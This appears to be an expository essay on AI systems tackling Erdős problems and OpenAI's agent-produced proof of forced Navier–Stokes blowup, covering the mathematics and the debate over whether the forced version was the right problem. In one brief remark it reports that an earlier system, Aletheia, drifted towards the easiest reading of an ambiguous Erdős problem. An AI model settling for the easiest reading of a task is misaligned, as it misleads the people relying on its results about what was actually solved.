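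*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Bloom, was designed to meet such objections. Bloom had criticized using his whole list as a benchmark because its problems differ so much in difficulty, importance and the effort people have spent on them. He chose the problems that seemed most difficult and interesting from the 652 then open. A human solution to any of them, positive or negative, had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Where Erdős's question was not well posed, Bloom picked the version that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest one.

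The result was 68 conjectures in Lean. Most came from the Formal Conjectures collection, and Bloom reviewed the 18 that software had newly translated. Each of five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to formally prove the conjecture or its negation. The models worked without human help or internet access, and comparator, the strict Lean checker, examined their proofs.

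Only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any. Adamczewski and Bloom also gave it further attempts, with larger budgets and varied settings, which they kept out of the score:

| | Spending | Conjectures solved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run, one attempt each | At most $300 per attempt | 2 (Problems 74 and 126) | 66 |
| All attempts together | More than $220,000 in total | 5 (also Problems 1, 548 and 571) | 63 |

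The 3 percent score is 2 out of 68, while the 63 problems still open in September are those left after all the attempts. At 3 percent and $300 an attempt, a solution costs about $10,000 on average. The model also disproved Problem 1 during the benchmark run, but this cost $405, so it didn't count towards the score.

A score of 3 percent means something different from an earlier agent's result of nine statements resolved out of 353, although the rates are similar. The earlier agent tried whatever people had already formalized. Its nine statements came from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven unambiguously resolved. In Problem 741, for instance, the answer depended on which meaning of "density" one chose.

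Choosing problems beforehand answers the charge of cheap wins because nobody can adjust the importance of a problem to its solution. After the fact, a short proof tempts people to say that the problem was never serious, as happened with Problem 124. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, shows why that inference is unsafe. It says that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices, a tree being a connected graph without cycles. Mathematicians had proved many special cases. GPT-6 Astra's proof of the whole conjecture counts the same thing in two ways:

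1. Arrange the n vertices in some order and count the neighbours of the first one. Add up this count over all n! orders. If the graph has m edges, the total is 2m(n − 1)!, because each edge contributes from both of its ends, and the remaining n − 1 vertices can follow in any order.
2. Suppose some tree with k vertices does not occur in the graph. An argument by induction then shows that the total is at most (k − 2)n!.
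3. Comparing the two gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more edges than this must contain the tree.

If this proof had appeared before Bloom made his selection, a sceptic might have dismissed the problem as easy but neglected. The selection is still one person's judgement, as Bloom himself says, and seven of the problems concern one of his favourite topics, sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. A problem's inclusion also doesn't guarantee that its solution contains new ideas, because even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method.

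### Isolated problems

Another objection is that few Erdős problems lead to further mathematics, however hard they are. In *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that most are individual problems whose solutions need not have broader implications. Mathematicians rarely cite the solution to an obscure one or think it worth submitting to a journal. Carlo Pagano, who had worked on several of them with Google DeepMind, wanted tests on problems "that we know are of broader interest".

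Sutherland and Pagano spoke in February, before the spring's two results. Bloom thought that some people had taken the point too far and decided that all Erdős problems were trivial. In April he responded with a list of ten important ones, including the unit distance problem, which OpenAI's model solved about a month later. But he and Adamczewski concede that many of the problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Even those solutions may be useful. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom hoped from the start that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones.

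In the *Remarks*, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto calls the unit distance disproof the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. But he notes that many people in his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, work on programmes rather than problems, and that a clever argument seldom settles well-known questions there without new theory. He wrote in May that AI had so far had minimal impact on such areas, though he didn't expect that to last.

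Disclosed use of AI still varied between fields over the following months. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) surveyed mathematics papers posted from March to August 2026 for authors' reports that AI had contributed to the mathematics itself. It found such reports in 11.7 percent of papers in combinatorics, where many Erdős problems belong, and in 3.7 percent of those in category theory, a much more abstract field known for linking distant areas. Some of the gap may come from different habits of disclosure. The survey also can't settle Litt's point, because it counts papers and named problems, whereas a programme may advance through a good definition or a question nobody had thought to ask.

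## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 and its external force

The Navier–Stokes problem is well known and connected to other mathematics. OpenAI published a proof on 8 September 2026 and said in an accompanying announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that it did not intend to claim the million-dollar prize. The proof settles C and D, the two of Fefferman's four alternatives that let the solver apply an external force to the fluid.

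### The theorem

OpenAI proves that for every viscosity ν > 0 there are a force f, a velocity u and a pressure p with these properties:

- The force is smooth, and it is zero outside a bounded region of space and a bounded interval of time.
- The fluid is at rest at time 0.
- The velocity and pressure are smooth and satisfy the Navier–Stokes equations at every time before 1, and both are zero outside a fixed bounded region.
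- The kinetic energy stays below a fixed bound.
- The highest speed in the fluid grows without bound as t approaches 1.

It is enough to prove this for ν = 1. For any other viscosity, the velocity u(x, t) becomes √ν u(x/√ν, t), the pressure becomes ν p(x/√ν, t) and the force becomes √ν f(x/√ν, t). Every term in the equation of motion is then multiplied by √ν, so the equation still holds, and the blowup still happens at time 1.

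A fluid that starts at rest and a force that vanishes outside a bounded region easily meet Fefferman's decay conditions. To prove C, OpenAI also has to exclude other solutions, which Jormakka's attempt on the periodic problem had failed to do. OpenAI proves that any smooth solution with bounded energy and the same force and initial state agrees with the constructed flow at every time before 1. If such a solution stayed smooth for all time, its speed near the blowup point would be bounded through time 1. But the constructed flow's speed there is unbounded as time approaches 1, so no solution with bounded energy stays smooth for all time.

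D follows because the whole flow fits inside a bounded region that can be made small enough for one periodic box. Copying the flow into every box gives a periodic flow with a periodic pressure.

This last step depends on the correction to Fefferman's text. Under the uncorrected wording, Tao's 2011 result implies that a proof of D would also refute B. OpenAI's theorem does not address B, so its construction proves D only under Clay's current wording.

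### An equation that any flow satisfies

A sceptic may suspect a trick, since any smooth incompressible flow satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations if one defines f as whatever the other terms leave over:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p.

OpenAI's paper makes the same observation and defines its own force in this way.

But if u blows up, f normally does too, as in the earlier example u = w(x)/(1 − t). So OpenAI had to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the terms on the right cancel precisely enough to keep f and all its derivatives finite.

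### Blowup in layers

The Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been working on this kind of cancellation for several years. Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, told Quanta Magazine, in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations had a singularity. Opinion began to shift in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found strong evidence of blowup for a fluid without viscosity in a cylinder. Computer-assisted arguments then came to dominate the field. Martínez-Zoroa, who was Córdoba's doctoral student, developed a method in his 2021 dissertation that doesn't require a computer.

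Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, describes their strategy for an abstract equation N(u) = f, where N stands for all the terms that involve the fluid's motion:

1. Start with a smooth flow u<sub>lo</sub> that varies only over fairly long distances, and its force f<sub>lo</sub>, so that N(u<sub>lo</sub>) = f<sub>lo</sub>.
2. Shortly before the blowup time, add a rapidly oscillating correction u<sub>hi</sub>. The force has to change by f<sub>hi</sub> = N(u<sub>lo</sub> + u<sub>hi</sub>) − N(u<sub>lo</sub>).
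3. Choose u<sub>hi</sub> so that this difference is almost zero. The correction to the flow can then be fairly large while the correction to the force is tiny.
4. Treat u<sub>lo</sub> + u<sub>hi</sub> as the new starting flow, and repeat with a much higher frequency.

After infinitely many rounds the flow blows up. Whether the force stays smooth depends on how quickly its corrections shrink. Suppose the nth correction has amplitude b<sub>n</sub> and frequency λ<sub>n</sub>, and the frequencies increase rapidly. Each derivative multiplies the correction's size by λ<sub>n</sub>, so its kth derivative has size b<sub>n</sub>λ<sub>n</sub><sup>k</sup>. If b<sub>n</sub> = λ<sub>n</sub><sup>−3</sup>, the second derivatives have sizes 1/λ<sub>n</sub> and a finite sum, but the third derivatives all have size about 1, so their sum does not converge and the total force is not smooth. If b<sub>n</sub>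 = λ<sub>n</sub><sup>−n</sup>, the kth derivatives have size λ<sub>n</sub><sup>k−n</sup>, which shrinks rapidly once n exceeds k, so the sum is finite for every k and the total force is smooth.

For years the forces in the programme's proofs were rough. In 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa proved blowup for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. According to OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*, their force had continuous first derivatives but not necessarily second ones. They then worked with Fan Zheng on a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, again with a rough force. In *Finite time singularities of smooth solutions for the 2D incompressible porous media* (2024), they obtained a source with derivatives of every order in space, for an equation that describes fluid seeping through a porous material.

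### From rough forces to smooth ones

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University extended the programme with heavy use of language models. With Matei Coiculescu, they first made the source for the porous-media equation smooth in time as well as space, in *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026). That paper also announces that, under the Euler equations, a fluid filling all of space can blow up when its initial velocity is smooth and zero outside a bounded region, and the force on it stays smooth up to and including the moment of blowup.

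The mechanism is easiest to follow in the Boussinesq equations, which describe a fluid that moves because warm parts rise and cold parts sink. Alpöge and Buckmaster, in *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, start with cold fluid above warm fluid, with the temperature falling with height at a rate A. Fluid that moves up a little is warmer than its new surroundings, so buoyancy pushes it up further. In the simplest case, a small temperature wave therefore grows like e<sup>√A t</sup>.

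A wave of amplitude 0.001 and frequency 1,000,000 changes the temperature by at most a thousandth of a degree, but the temperature gradient within it reaches 1,000. That gradient can serve as A for the next, finer wave, which grows faster because its A is larger. If the gradients increase quickly enough, the stages become so short that infinitely many fit into a finite time. The temperature stays bounded throughout while its gradient becomes infinite.

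Two features of the waves keep the force small. Each wave moves fluid at right angles to the direction in which the wave varies, so it does not carry itself along, and the term multiplying the new velocity by the new temperature vanishes. A wave's motion would still disturb the next wave, so Alpöge and Buckmaster steer each one until its rotation has died away and only the temperature gradient remains.

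According to Laín-Sanclemente's *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (2026), the force in constructions of this type introduces each layer at a small size and corrects for approximation errors. Adding further small layers that cancel the roughest part of the force makes it smoother. A fixed number of these extra layers gives the force a fixed number of derivatives, so the number must increase without limit towards the blowup time to give it derivatives of every order, as in the arithmetic above.

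This approach is harder to apply to the full Navier–Stokes problem because viscosity damps a wave of frequency λ at a rate proportional to λ², and the layers need ever higher frequencies. Alpöge and Buckmaster had an unverified proof for weakened viscosity when they released their results late on 7 September. Tao wrote that night that the remaining goal, Navier–Stokes blowup with a smooth force, looked feasible in the near future, and perhaps even blowup with no force. OpenAI announced its proof about 12 hours after the pair's release.

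### A vortex that shrinks as it speeds up

OpenAI's flow is a column of fluid spinning around a vertical axis. In the central part of the column, fluid spirals in towards the axis and leaves upwards and downwards along it, which makes room for more fluid to come in. Fluid speeds up as it moves inwards, like a skater who pulls in her arms. Without friction, fluid that halves its distance from the axis circles it twice as fast.

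The column shrinks towards a single point at time t = 1. Its dimensions and speeds follow powers of the remaining time, τ = 1 − t, with exponents that involve a fixed number h between 0 and 1/100. The last column of the table uses h = 0.005 and ignores constant factors.

| Quantity | Size | One millionth of a time unit before blowup |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | τ<sup>1/2</sup> | 0.001 |
| Height | τ<sup>1/2−h</sup> | 0.00107 |
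| Speed around and along the axis | τ<sup>−1/2−h</sup> | 1,070 |
| Speed towards the axis | at most τ<sup>−1/2</sup> | 1,000 |
| Kinetic energy of the core | τ<sup>1/2−3h</sup> | 0.0012 |

The energy is the volume, of order τ<sup>3/2−h</sup>, times the square of the speed, of order τ<sup>−1−2h</sup>. The volume shrinks faster than the square of the speed grows, so the energy tends to zero even as the speed tends to infinity.

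OpenAI's announcement compares the vortex to spaghetti, but the vortex stretches extremely slowly. Its ratio of height to radius grows like τ<sup>−h</sup>, where τ is the time remaining. Since h is below 1/100, the ratio increases tenfold only when less than 10<sup>−100</sup> of a time unit remains.

The exponent h matters even though it is tiny. If h were zero, height and radius would shrink at the same rate, every speed would grow like τ<sup>−1/2</sup>, and the flow would be self-similar in the classical sense, keeping one fixed shape at every scale. Earlier theorems rule out most such solutions when there is no force, as Lei and Ren (2026), two mathematicians at Fudan University, recall in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, their detailed retelling of OpenAI's construction. Because h is above zero, friction along the axis is weaker than friction across it by a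 factor of τ<sup>2h</sup>, and OpenAI uses this factor to correct the vortex step by step.

It also means that the vortex cannot blow up on its own. Its angular momentum, measured as distance from the axis times speed around it, grows like τ<sup>−h</sup> in the core. In a flow that is symmetric around the axis, this quantity could never become infinite, because inward motion conserves it, friction only evens it out, and a smooth force can add only a finite amount before time 1. A motion that varies with the angle around the axis therefore has to carry angular momentum into the core.

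### What has to cancel

The scales in the table give the size of each term in the equation for the speed around the axis:

| Term | How its size arises | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of change | Speed ÷ remaining time | τ<sup>−3/2−h</sup> |
| Transport by the inflow | Inward speed × speed ÷ radius | τ<sup>−3/2−h</sup> |
| Transport along the axis | Speed² ÷ height | τ<sup>−3/2−h</sup> |
| Friction across the radius | Speed ÷ radius² | τ<sup>−3/2−h</sup> |
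| Friction along the axis | Speed ÷ height² | τ<sup>−3/2+h</sup> |

A millionth of a time unit before the blowup, each of these terms is around a billion. Two terms in the direction towards the axis are even larger, of order τ<sup>−3/2−2h</sup>. They are the acceleration that keeps the fluid turning in a circle and the pressure gradient that produces it.

Cancelling 99 percent of a quantity that grows without bound leaves a remainder that also grows without bound. Even a remainder that tends to zero may not be enough. Suppose it has size τ⁵ and varies over distances comparable to the radius, τ<sup>1/2</sup>. Each derivative across the radius then divides its size by about τ<sup>1/2</sup>, so the tenth derivative has size about 1 and the eleventh blows up. The same happens with any fixed power of τ after enough derivatives. The remainder near the blowup therefore has to vanish faster than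 every power of τ, as e<sup>−1/τ</sup> does. OpenAI calls such a remainder *flat*.

Choosing the right shape for the vortex achieves most of this in most of the flow. Inside the core, OpenAI solves the equations for the shape so that the largest terms balance. Far from the axis, the fluid circles more slowly at greater distances, and only friction changes its speed. That outer flow satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations exactly and needs no force. OpenAI has to join the two flows in a ring-shaped zone between them, where the terms do not balance and leave a remainder of the full size τ<sup>−3/2−h</sup>. If OpenAI had stopped at this point, the sceptic would have been right, because the flow would solve the equations only with a force that becomes infinite.

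### Waves that supply the missing push

OpenAI fills the gap with the fluid's own motion, adding short-lived waves, or pulses, in the zone between core and exterior. Their velocity averages to zero around each ring, but the momentum they carry does not. Suppose a pulse's outward speed and its extra speed around the axis are both cos s, where s runs through full cycles around the ring. Each speed averages to zero, but their product, cos² s, averages to 1/2. Fluid moving outwards circles the axis faster than the main flow, and fluid moving inwards circles it more slowly, so both carry angular momentum outwards. Where this transport varies with radius, it pushes on the main flow as a force would.

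The required strength follows from the table. Pulses of speed a transport momentum at a rate of order a², and their push is of order a² divided by the radius τ<sup>1/2</sup>. For this to match τ<sup>−3/2−h</sup>, a² must be of order τ<sup>−1−h</sup>, so a is of order τ<sup>−1/2−h/2</sup>. This speed also becomes infinite, but more slowly than the main vortex's.

The pulses must not need a large force of their own. In a rotating fluid, a parcel that circles slightly faster than its neighbours drifts outwards. If the rotation slows steeply enough with distance from the centre, the parcel is then even faster relative to its new neighbours, and it drifts further. A pulse can therefore start from an exponentially small push and grow by taking energy from the vortex. Meanwhile, the differences in rotation wind the pulse up and shorten its wavelength, which strengthens the viscous friction until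 the pulse decays. Viscosity, the main obstacle to building ever finer layers, thus ends each pulse at the right time. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) shows that a pulse's strength follows roughly a bell curve in time. OpenAI can cut off the tails of this curve, and the resulting errors vanish at the singularity.

The transport depends on the square of a pulse's amplitude, so changing the amplitude's sign doesn't reverse it. OpenAI uses two families of pulses that carry angular and vertical momentum in different proportions, and it shapes the vortex so that the missing transport is always a positive combination of the two. In the middle plane, this requires a slight asymmetry between the upward and downward flow, because the pulses there would not grow strongly enough in a perfectly symmetric vortex.

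Even then, the pulses cancel only the largest part of the remainder. OpenAI removes the rest by repeating a cycle of corrections. The formula (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² illustrates one step of the cycle, where a is the original pulse, which stays fixed, and b is a much smaller pulse that OpenAI adds. The term 2ab can have either sign, so with both families available it can correct the transport in any direction. The still smaller b² becomes part of the error for the next cycle.

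Each cycle improves the remainder by a factor of about τ<sup>h/10</sup>. Since h is below 1/100, gaining a single power of τ takes more than a thousand cycles, and making the remainder flat takes infinitely many. OpenAI confines later corrections to ever smaller neighbourhoods of the blowup, so only finitely many are present at any place and time before it, and their sum is smooth there.

Specialists disagree on how to classify the result. Laín-Sanclemente separates self-similar blowups, in which one shape shrinks to a point, from layer cascades, and lists OpenAI's proof among the cascades. Lei and Ren contrast it with the layered constructions because its pulses supply momentum to a vortex that is already collapsing. I think the construction combines the two types, because the speed becomes infinite in a nearly self-similar vortex while an infinite sequence of waves keeps the force smooth.

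### What the force still does

Near the point and moment of blowup, the force equals this flat remainder, so it and all its derivatives tend to zero where the speed becomes infinite. The force is larger at other places and times, where it sets the fluid moving from rest and keeps the flow within a bounded region. To confine the flow, OpenAI multiplies the vortex by a function that falls smoothly to zero some distance away, and the force balances the error this introduces into the equations.

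These two uses of the force are fairly harmless, and neither makes the speed infinite. But the construction also needs the force to start each new pulse with an exponentially small push, because friction would leave almost nothing of an earlier pulse by the time a later one has to grow. The pushes can be this weak because the vortex amplifies the pulses. They are still not zero, so the theorem gives no information about a fluid without them. It therefore proves C but does not refute A, even though the infinite speed comes almost entirely from the fluid's own motion.

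### How OpenAI chose the forced version

According to OpenAI's announcement, the company heard rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems, and on 1 September it began running groups of agents on every open Millennium problem and a few others. The agents used a new internal model that OpenAI had been training since 28 August. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and agents in the same group could exchange messages.

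OpenAI's staff had read Fefferman's list of Navier–Stokes statements and seen that two of them, C and D, could be proved using an external force. They suggested A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. The agents therefore did not discover the force as a gap in the wording, whereas Aletheia drifted towards the easiest reading of an ambiguous Erdős problem.

OpenAI had also given its agents some problems it considered easier, including blowup for the Euler equations with no force. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. Like the layered constructions, their proof uses waves that amplify ever finer waves, but it puts all of them into the initial velocity. Each wave starts so small that the sum is smooth, and the waves then grow one after another. The result surprised OpenAI's researchers, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising of the large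 problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof to read.

Refuting A or B would need the same kind of flow as an unforced Euler proof, but with friction added. A very fine wave present at time 0 would have to survive that friction until it was needed, whereas a force can start the wave just beforehand. This is probably one reason the forced version was solved first, though the announcement doesn't include how many agents worked on A and B or how far they got.

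People also intervened while the agents were working. They switched to a version of the model that had been trained further when it became available. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had received such help.

That group had about 10,000 agents running at once. They reached the proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments a language model writes in. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. Quanta Magazine reports that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, put the computing cost at several million dollars.

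Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of his progress with Alpöge and adopted the method they were using, according to Scientific American. OpenAI says that a rumour about the pair prompted its effort, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before they released it. However, it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

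OpenAI recognizes the pair's priority on the forced Euler equations, and both sides used an approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had introduced. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that those two were the heroes of the story. Their programme shows that specialists had studied blowup with a force for its own sake for years before any model attempted C. But the way OpenAI organized its search also favoured the forced version. If groups work on all four alternatives at once and then shift their effort to whichever looks most promising, the first one solved will tend to be the easiest, whether or not it is the one most people wanted answered.

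## The dispute over whether it was the right problem, September 2026

Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, accepted that OpenAI had settled the Clay Institute's problem but held that the main problem about the Navier–Stokes equations was still unsolved. Howlett explains this view in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Scientific American, 21 September). Most experts want to know whether a fluid can reach infinite speed through its own internal forces, and a result that depends on a carefully designed push from outside doesn't answer that question.

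Specialists already preferred the version without a force before OpenAI's proof. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (clvnkhr, 2026), a June write-up of a lecture by the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano, gives the Clay problem roughly as the question whether a fluid with a smooth initial velocity stays smooth for all time or can form a singularity. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Equation*, written for general readers, gives the basic open questions as whether solutions exist and whether they are unique. Neither summary includes a force. This is weak evidence by itself, because short summaries leave things out, but Luis Martínez-Zoroa also told Howlett that most other groups had been working without a force.

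His collaborator Diego Córdoba defended including the force, telling Howlett that it "makes complete sense" because all the fluids we know of are under some external force.

That is true of real fluids, but gravity, the most familiar force, doesn't help his case. Gravity is the gradient of a potential, f = −∇φ, so we can count φ as part of the pressure, and the velocity is the same as with no force. (The sea is different because it has a free surface, but the Clay problem has no surfaces.) OpenAI's force can't be of this kind, because the fluid starts at rest and a gradient force would leave it at rest.

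Córdoba's argument works better for forces that do stir a fluid, such as a propeller, Quanta Magazine's example. According to Howlett, mathematicians consider the forced version disconnected from reality, but realism can't decide the matter for either side. Quanta Magazine points out that real fluids consist of molecules, so singularities in the equations have no immediate practical consequences. This applies equally to the unforced version. Silvestre's objection is stronger as a claim about which question mathematicians wanted answered.

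### What Fefferman and the Clay Institute said

Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". The magazine reports no reservation from him about the force. In the official description, he doesn't explain why the leeway he gave solvers took the form of a force.

Some earlier blowup results, such as the 2013 work on a fluid in a cylinder, depend on a boundary. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he finds the case without a boundary more interesting, because a singularity near a wall may come from the fluid's interaction with the wall, whereas without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". By the same reasoning, he might find a singularity less interesting if an outside force produces it.

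OpenAI's flow is a mixed case by that test, because the fluid itself produces nearly all of the behavior but still needs the force to start its pulses. Fefferman could therefore welcome the result and still keep his reason for excluding walls, though he hasn't said publicly that this is his view.

The Clay Mathematics Institute avoided the issue in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September. It wrote that the problem had "apparently been settled", hoped for new human understanding and promised a deliberately unhurried evaluation. A day earlier, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) had called the solution a milestone, partly because of how mathematicians and AI models had produced it together.

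The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, referred more cautiously to "claims" that somebody had settled the problem. The institute added that its prize rules rest on two principles, correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. It did not mention the force in either statement, and it did not say whether a proof of C would qualify.

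The institute has been more specific about credit. Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) reports that it will pay special attention to whether the solution depends crucially on earlier findings, which matters most to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Clay's two-year waiting period makes a ruling before late 2028 unlikely. The force may not be much of an obstacle to a favorable ruling, since even Silvestre grants that OpenAI settled the problem on Clay's list.

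### Whether "loophole" is the right word

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* predicted that some mathematicians would say the problem had been solved only "through a loophole". Howlett later wrote that the language model had found and exploited a loophole in the framing of the question.

The model didn't find it, because OpenAI's staff had suggested C and D to some of the agents. The more interesting part of the charge is that the wording let through something it should have kept out. Earlier cases help to test this:

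| What the wording allowed | How it got there | What the argument took |
|---|---|---|
| a = n in Erdős Problem 728 | The displayed problem had no upper bound on a and b | One line |
| Too many vertices in Erdős Problem 75 | Erdős left out a limit that he had stated elsewhere | A short deduction from a 2020 theorem |
| A pressure that doesn't repeat from box to box | Fefferman forgot a condition, and an erratum supplies it | Explicit formulas, which did not prove D |
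| A force in C and D | Fefferman wrote it in and set conditions on it | 88 hours of work by large groups of AI agents, after years of human research |

Only the last entry was deliberate. The institute corrected the missing condition on the pressure and left the force alone.

The established theory also covered forces. Fefferman's survey includes a theorem by Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg about *weak solutions*, a broader class of solutions that may have singularities. Such solutions exist for every initial velocity and force that meet Fefferman's conditions, and the points where the speed is unbounded are too few to fill even a curve in space and time. OpenAI's flow, which has a single singular point, is consistent with this theorem.

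The wording may still have rested on a mistaken expectation. Scientific American reported that most experts leave the force out because they assume any blowup should be the same with or without it. Someone who believed this in 2000 could have deliberately included a force in C as a harmless convenience, based on a wrong guess about how C related to the unforced problem. Fefferman's phrase about keeping "the heart of the problem" fits this explanation, but it also fits the view that forced breakdown is interesting in its own right.

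The difficulty of the proof suggests that C has no trivial solution of the kind that a = n provides, but it can't show that a statement matches the intended question. Problem 75 had a respectable proof even though its statement was wrong. C is also, by design, no harder than the unforced problem of breakdown in the whole of space.

The closest precedent is Problem 124, which Erdős had published in an easier and a harder form. There too, a system proved the easier form, and people disagreed about whether it was the one that mattered. But Erdős may have miswritten his easier form, whereas Fefferman wrote C on purpose, and its proof was difficult. "Loophole" describes an accident in the wording, but C was an official alternative that most specialists had neglected. Silvestre says that the Clay problem is settled and the main one isn't, which makes the same complaint without suggesting that anybody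 cheated.

### Smooth forces and analytic forces

Whether the neglected alternative could lead to the main problem depends on what happens when one tries to remove the force. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) gave a partial answer in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* on 17 September, nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

Their theorem depends on the difference between smooth and analytic functions. A smooth function has derivatives of every order. An *analytic* function also equals its power series near each point, as polynomials, sines and exponentials do. The function that is 0 for x ≤ 0 and e<sup>−1/x</sup> for x > 0 is smooth but not analytic. All its derivatives at 0 are zero, so its power series there is zero too, but the function is positive for every x > 0. At x = 0.1, for example, it is about 0.000045.

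An analytic function can't do this. If it is zero on a small ball inside a larger region, it is zero throughout the region, a result called the identity theorem. All its derivatives are zero just inside the edge of the part where it is zero, so by continuity they are also zero on the edge. Near an edge point the function equals its power series, whose coefficients come from those derivatives, so it is also zero a little way beyond. The part where it is zero therefore has no edge inside the region and must fill it.

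OpenAI's force is smooth but not analytic, because it is zero outside a bounded region. An analytic force with that property would be zero everywhere.

### The theorem

Constantin and colleagues consider a flow that is smooth up to some final time and ask whether it can become singular then at a given point on an axis. Write τ for the time remaining. They assume three things:

- The force is analytic in space at every earlier time, and the force and its first two derivatives in space stay bounded up to the end. A force of zero qualifies, and so does uniform gravity.
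- The velocity, averaged around the axis, obeys the upper limits that OpenAI's vortex obeys. Its size is at most a constant times τ<sup>−1/2</sup> towards or away from the axis and τ<sup>−1/2−h</sup> around and along it, with matching limits on its first two derivatives. OpenAI's h is below 1/100, but here it can be anything between 0 and 1/2.
- At every earlier time the flow is exactly symmetric around the axis inside some ball centred on the point. The ball may shrink to nothing at any rate. In OpenAI's flow its radius is proportional to τ<sup>1/2</sup>.

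Under these assumptions, the speed near the point stays bounded, so no singularity forms. OpenAI's flow satisfies the last two assumptions and fails only the first.

The key step spreads the symmetry of the core to the whole region:

1. By a classical theorem of Kahane, an analytic force gives an analytic velocity at each time before the end. This relies on viscosity, which smooths the motion.
2. Choose an angle, rotate the entire flow about the axis by that angle, and subtract the result from the original flow. The difference is analytic too.
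3. Inside the core the difference is zero, because rotating a symmetric flow doesn't change it.
4. By the identity theorem the difference is zero in the whole region. This holds for every angle, so the flow is symmetric everywhere and not only in the core.
5. The velocity now equals its own average around the axis, so the limits on the average apply to the full velocity.

The argument treats one moment at a time, so it holds however fast the core shrinks. It also shows what OpenAI gained by using a force that is smooth but not analytic. OpenAI's pulses vary with the angle around the axis and have to stop completely at the edge of a perfectly symmetric core. With an analytic force they can't stop there, so either they reach into the core or there are no pulses at all.

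### Why symmetric flows with these limits stay regular

For OpenAI's own vortex, the contradiction is almost immediate at this point. Its angular momentum grows without bound in the core, which can't happen in a symmetric flow with a bounded force.

The theorem covers more than OpenAI's vortex, however. It applies to any flow that stays below the stated limits, including one that spins less and might become singular in some other way. Constantin and colleagues rule this out by zooming in:

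1. Suppose the fluid keeps being stretched or squeezed at a rate of about 1/τ as the end approaches. Magnify it at those moments, taking τ<sup>1/2</sup> as the unit of length across the axis and τ<sup>1/2−h</sup> along it.
2. Over a time τ, friction across a length ℓ has a relative strength of τ/ℓ². In the magnified picture it is therefore 1 across the axis and τ<sup>2h</sup> along it, so only friction across the axis survives in the limit. The angular momentum is multiplied by τ<sup>h</sup>, which also tends to zero.
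3. Spin around the axis feeds a rolling motion in the planes through the axis, like the motion in a smoke ring. Once the spin has dropped out, nothing feeds the rolling. The flow carries it along and friction spreads it. It also tends to zero in the distant past of the magnified picture, and a comparison argument then shows that it is zero throughout.
4. An incompressible flow with bounded velocity and no rolling can't keep stretching the fluid. This contradicts the supposition, so the rate must become small compared with 1/τ.
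5. A quantity that grows at a rate of c/τ increases like τ<sup>−c</sup>. Since the stretching rate eventually falls below c/τ for every positive c, the speed around the axis grows more slowly than any power of 1/τ. An estimate of the total squared vorticity, which measures local rotation, then keeps the speed bounded to the end.

Some of these effects set in very slowly. With h = 0.005, the factor τ<sup>h</sup> falls to a tenth only when τ is 10<sup>−200</sup>. This doesn't affect the proof, which depends only on the limit.

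Friction across the axis was the main new difficulty. In a companion paper on flows that shrink equally in all directions, every friction term disappears under magnification, and the mathematicians can follow the rolling motion back along the paths of the fluid. Here part of the friction remains, so they had to use the comparison argument instead.

### What this means for the force

The theorem implies that if a flow has the two features and becomes singular, the force can't be analytic. The force may be extremely small near the singular point, but it can't be exactly zero throughout any ball around that point for any final stretch of time, however short. So one can't run OpenAI's construction until the last moment, switch the force off near the centre and keep the same kind of flow to the end.

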